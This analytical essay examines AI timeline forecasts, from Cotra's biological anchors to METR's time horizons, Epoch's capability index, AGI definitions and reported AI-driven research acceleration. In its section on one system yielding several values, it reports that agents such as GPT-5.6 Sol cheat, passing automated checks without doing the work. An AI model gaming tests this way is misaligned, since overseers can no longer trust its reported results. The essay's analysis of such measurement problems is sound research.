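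We can also learn little about the anchors from such a date. Because effective compute is growing more than tenfold a year, anchors that differ by ten orders of magnitude give dates only about ten years apart. If transformative AI does arrive in the early 2030s, several of the anchors will look right.

Cotra could perhaps have seen how much her forecast depended on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. The writer Nostalgebraist had warned that such a complicated forecast might depend on one or two numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used a single value for how fast methods improve instead of a range. A range would have given early dates a higher probability. Cotra's model gave only a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

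### Were the anchors themselves the problem?

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong rejects his claim that one input was to blame. Rough estimates work, it argues, when each input is approximately right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of about 2, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

But if an input has nothing to do with the answer, averaging it with others doesn't help. The reply gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5 per cent growth but puts a 10 per cent chance on the Second Coming, which ends all work, and another 10 per cent on aliens who make everyone rich. The two cancel out and leave a sensible median, but nobody should trust the rest of that economist's work. On this view, the nematodes in the evolution anchor are a similar reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

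Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium one barely changes the date. The table supports his arithmetic. The medium anchor alone gives 2045 with the original trends, and the weighted model gave 2052, so the averaging did not cause the late date. But the medium anchor could be as badly grounded as the others.

Cotra's allowance of ten times the brain's computation depends on the assumption that human technology falls short of nature by a similar factor in many fields. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one defender of Cotra's report considers its method flawed but better than the alternatives. Even so, the defender calls the support for this assumption "very small and fragile", since it consists of one eight-page document. More comparisons, made at several dates, would better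 test whether the gap is similar across fields.

Alexander considers the short neural-network anchor ruled out by METR's results, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This confuses METR's task time horizon, which describes what a finished system can do, with Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes its training. A model could learn to complete a day's work from feedback that arrives within seconds. Success on long tasks therefore doesn't count against the short anchor, and may support it, because it suggests that training with long waits for feedback is less necessary than Cotra feared.

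The lifetime anchor is therefore the only one with substantial evidence against it. The others may stay untested even after transformative AI arrives, if its developers use methods very different from those of 2020.

The LessWrong reply also argues that inference compute changed the trend. Each earlier generation of GPT models used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only 2.5 times as much as GPT-4. Developers got much of the improvement by having models reason at length before answering, which Cotra's model did not include. Alexander accepts that progress sped up in 2024 for this reason but thinks the effect is too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude. One commenter on the reply adds that as reasoning gets longer, it soon costs more than hiring a person.

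The reply is right that training compute alone has become a worse guide to ability, but this explains little of why Cotra's date was so late. In the worked example, if methods improve threefold a year from 2020 and every other assumption stays the same, the medium anchor moves from 2045 to about 2033.

A less charitable explanation is that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date sounded reasonable in 2020. A critic who suggested this pointed out that in 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 mostly because she had thought and talked about the subject more, not because of new events. Alexander came to doubt this explanation because she had hardly any other research on algorithmic progress to use. Both points have some force, since she had little choice of evidence on algorithmic progress but a good deal of freedom in setting the weights and the effective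 horizon length.

### Has the date itself failed?

Only the much earlier arrival of transformative AI could refute a median in the 2050s, and that has not happened. Some forecasters still give similar dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

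Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, their estimates imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance by 2052, so these experts are, if anything, slightly more cautious than she was, although the milestones differ.

People closer to the original report now expect much earlier dates. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2025 discussion, he puts the chance above 50 per cent by about 2031. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

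The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects the earliest dates of all but has revised them repeatedly. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI overtaking people in 2027. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that by December 2025 the group's model gave May 2031 for largely automated programming and July 2034 for superintelligence. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group reviewed its scenario in February 2026, found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, and moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

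The group still forecasts in effective compute but no longer bases the requirement on the brain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) base it on how AI systems perform. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The researchers estimate how quickly this gain doubles and extend the trend until a company would rather dismiss its programmers than give up AI for programming.

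Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the August forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted that an AI system able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought AI caused most of this acceleration, but would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

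If the estimate is right, it strongly supports an early date. But it concerns one company, and the people who used it warn that their quick analysis may contain errors. The group's central dates had moved back by about four years and forward again in just over a year and a half, so any particular year it names deserves little weight. The larger disagreement, between 2027 and 2050, is partly because the dates refer to different milestones. AI could replace AI researchers well before it outperforms strong professionals in every office job.

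One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* proposed judging whether Cotra or Yudkowsky had been closer by when AI could run the economy without people. The participant put Cotra's median at about 2056 and inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for Yudkowsky from a bet he made in 2017 and a remark in 2022. The participant gave a 55 per cent chance that such AI would arrive before 2037, which would favour Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a date. He had said that nobody knew, and that if he had to name a direction, Cotra's date was too late. Her error about algorithmic progress was in that direction, although AI could still arrive later than she forecast.

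## Do tests against people give a better unit, and is there one human-level line?

We can't use counts of synapses or operations to rank a person against a language model unless we know how well each turns those resources into ability. Giving both the same tasks avoids that problem. It also lets us replace FLOP with the time a person takes to do a piece of work, a unit that doesn't depend on a theory of the brain.

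### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR uses this unit for its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks it for the leading models at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 software and research tasks that a program could score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from four file names. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and involves a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

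Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers recorded their times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and estimated the length themselves. Each AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempted every task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

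p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the model a 43 per cent chance of success on an eight-hour task, 71 per cent on a one-hour task, and 95 per cent only on tasks of about two minutes. The last figure is calculated rather than measured, since Kwa and colleagues consider their data too limited for success rates that high. Someone who can check the work and try again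 might reasonably call this a five-hour model, but even 27 minutes is too generous for someone who needs to rely on it.

The gap between the two figures also shows that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Fogelson and colleagues cite a simple theory in which a task consists of n equally hard steps and the model fails each one with a small probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q then has about

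n ≈ −ln(q) / ε steps

so the 50 per cent time horizon should be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1 times the 80 per cent one, whatever ε is. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of 4 to 6 for the models they tested, and for Opus 4.5 it is nearly 11. The model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some very long ones, which a constant error rate per step doesn't explain.

People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of their 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks. METR uses the successful attempts to set the length of each task, so the scale has no point at which a model matches people. A time horizon of 40 hours means a model completes half of the tasks that take a successful person a working week. It doesn't mean the model is as good as that person, who can also work on one project for years.

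The measured task lengths have risen quickly. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes, and estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240 days). In November 2026, METR published revised results with longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about a working week long, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

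Individual values are much less certain than the trend. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of that uncertainty is shared by all models, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all their values and leave the trend much the same.

### One system, several values

The table shows how much a result can change when the model stays the same.

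| Model | What differs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Required success rate (50% or 80%) | 4 h 49 min or 27 min |
| GPT-5 | METR's first or second set of tasks | 2 h 17 min or about 3 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | How METR scored attempts that cheated | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | With or without written reasoning (on different tasks) | About a working week, or 8 min to 1 hour |
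| GPT-6 Astra | Software around the model on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

METR (2026) reports that the change of tasks in January 2026 lowered the values of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. Costa compared seven systems on both sets of tasks and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If that is right, the revision stretched the scale, and multiplying all the old values by the same number will not convert them into new ones.

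An agent cheats when it passes the automatic check without doing the work. Its time horizon is longer if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. Neither rule is obviously correct, because a clever cheat takes skill but leaves the job undone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A 24-fold difference equals about 16 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months.

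Written reasoning also makes a large difference, because it lets a model spend more inference compute on a task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that without written reasoning, the model's 50 per cent time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate comes from different tasks, so the ratio to a working week isn't exact, but the tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

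ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own tools. Both results came out on the same day. The adapter included features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. The standard software gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the adapter may be closer to what a customer can use. Both scores depend on the software as well as the model, just as a person's score might depend on whether they could take notes.

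### An index without a human value

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 59 tests, so a change to any one of them matters less. Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models. It first rescales each test so that guessing scores zero. If a test is known to contain errors, it also adjusts the top of the scale so that a perfect model could still reach 1. It takes each model's best result on each test across different settings and leaves out models with fewer than four results. It then fits one general ability score to each model, using the S-shaped curves described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

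The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 therefore means that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It doesn't place the model above or below any person, because Epoch AI used no human scores to set the scale. People could take the same tests, but the human score would depend on who took them.

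The index is good at ranking models, including within a field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in that field. But these numbers compare Astra only with other models, so they don't show whether it is closer to a human mathematician than to a human programmer.

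Some writers convert the index into human time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80 per cent time horizon. The two measures are not fully independent, because METR's results are among Epoch AI's 59 tests. Naam compares the converted values with records that OpenAI and Google published of their staff's own use of AI. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The converted values were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

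### Which people?

A large part of that gap may come from who was timed. METR's professionals were skilled but new to each task, whereas researchers at OpenAI know their own code. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity by giving some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

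Dividing Naam's 33 by 5 to 18 leaves an unexplained factor of about 2 to 7. Real work is also messier than a test. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for features such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The OpenAI and Google records are therefore good evidence that a benchmark time horizon overstates what models do for experts in their own field, but weaker evidence that it is wrong about newcomers.

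ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test by the ARC Prize Foundation, has the same difficulty in a simpler form. Its test-takers solved 60 per cent of the tasks on average, yet every task was solved by at least two of them. A model that scored 80 per cent would do better than the average test-taker but worse than the group, so whether it was above human level would depend on which comparison was used. Costa recommends reporting who took part in any human baseline and how expert they were, and giving people and models the same tools and time.

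Definitions of human-level AI differ in the same way. *Levels of AGI* (Google DeepMind researchers, 2023) places ChatGPT at its lowest level, "Emerging", which requires a system to be at least as good as an unskilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) instead scores ten abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people revised, uses a definition based on work.

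| Definition | Compared with | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Median skilled adult | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Expert" | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The same |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten abilities with equal weight |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th percentile of professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
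| Sarma and colleagues | "Human level", with no percentile | Most economically valuable work |

Changing the last column can matter more than changing the middle one. A system that outperformed the best lawyer, programmer and accountant but couldn't teach a class would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and might pass the one Sarma and colleagues use.

Separate scores for each ability are more informative, as long as readers don't look only at the total. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 57 per cent, where 100 would match a well-educated adult. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An adult who couldn't form new memories would be severely disabled, and the total of 57 per cent doesn't show this. The scores are a year old and don't cover any 2026 models. Google DeepMind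 researchers also list ten abilities in a 2026 proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and suggest comparing a system's result on each one with the spread of scores in a representative sample of adults.

### Ahead of most experts and behind them

The unevenness has persisted as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has already helped to solve open problems. Few professional mathematicians could do as well across so many branches of the subject.

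But the leading models still do badly at some parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since.

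METR's November results, from newer tests, point in the same direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, three days before METR published these results, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, though OpenAI's chief executive, whom he quotes, also admits that the new models need work to be "nice to work with".

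One likely cause is the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is much harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm. Automatic tests also need answers that software can check, so they tend to measure the abilities that developers can train most easily. Time horizons and combined indexes therefore probably make models look more able than they are across work in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

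METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon measure to self-driving, operating a computer and other tasks, using a version of the method that needs less detailed data. Kwa and colleagues had already found that time horizons can differ by a large factor between fields. A model therefore has many time horizons, and the well-known one is for software.

### How long does it take to pass people?

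Even in a single narrow skill, human level is a range, and in games researchers can track AI's progress from beginner to champion. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players, and that Go programs took at least 30. Individual systems have since covered that range much faster. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and within 36 hours was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

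How sudden the passage looks depends on the unit. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a beginner has 1,000 points and the champion 2,850. The champion's odds against the beginner are then

10^((2,850 − 1,000) / 400) ≈ 42,000 to 1

A program that started level with the beginner and gained 40 Elo points a year would catch the champion after 46 years. Its rating would rise steadily, but its score against the champion would stay below 9 per cent for the first 36 years, then rise from 9 to 91 per cent over the next 20.

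Fogelson and colleagues use this distinction to explain why measures of the same ability can support opposite conclusions. A win rate can't go above 100 per cent, so weaker systems eventually catch up with the leaders on it. They point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so the best programs' lead over the phone no longer matters for beating one. The best programs may still stay ahead in playing strength, which has no such ceiling. The same difference exists between success at one-hour tasks, which has a limit, and the time horizon, which doesn't.

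The choice between the two depends on what someone wants from the system. Once AI can do one-hour jobs reliably, further progress hardly matters to a company that needs only those, but it keeps mattering to a company that wants to hand over ever longer projects.

### A line drawn by effects

One response is to give up the idea of a human-level threshold. If every skill has its own range of human ability and its own date when AI matches people, a definition that requires AI to match people at everything is met only on the last of those dates. By then, AI will be far better than people at most other skills, so there may never be a system whose abilities resemble a person's. The last skill could also be an obscure task that few people care about. Requiring only "most" tasks avoids this, but then the date depends on who makes the list and how they divide work into tasks.

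The best reply is that people usually care about AI's effects on the world, which have thresholds even if ability doesn't. An employer who wants to replace a team doesn't need a system with the same mixture of strengths. Speed or many attempts in one part of the job can make up for poor judgment in another. One could therefore draw the line where AI can do all the work in a stated set of jobs, at a stated quality, for no more than people cost. Whether AI has reached that line is a clear question, and uneven ability matters only if a weakness stops the work from getting done.

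However, such a line depends on its wording as much as any other. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to put AI to use, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A job is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better should be able to do every job. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from asking about "jobs" instead of "tasks".

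AI can also have large effects before it can fully replace a worker. Suppose it does 90 per cent of the work in a job almost instantly and none of the rest. One person could then do the work of ten, although AI could not do the whole job of any of them. Nine of the ten might lose their jobs before AI crossed a line defined as full replacement.

AI companies have started to define thresholds by AI's effect on their own research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined that threshold as an effect equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough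 to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before puts the company close to that line, but it is hard to tell on which side. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the measured figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a speed of about 1.7 times, slightly below the line. But Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the line has probably been crossed.

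The cause of the acceleration is also open to dispute. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

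The figure of 1.9 also comes from an index of test scores, mostly on tasks that are easy to check. METR noted that this could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. So although Anthropic defined this threshold by an effect, it currently relies on a unit taken from tests. The threshold is also weak evidence of whether AI can replace people. Anthropic's staff told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, and that most research progress came with its help rather than from work it did entirely by itself.
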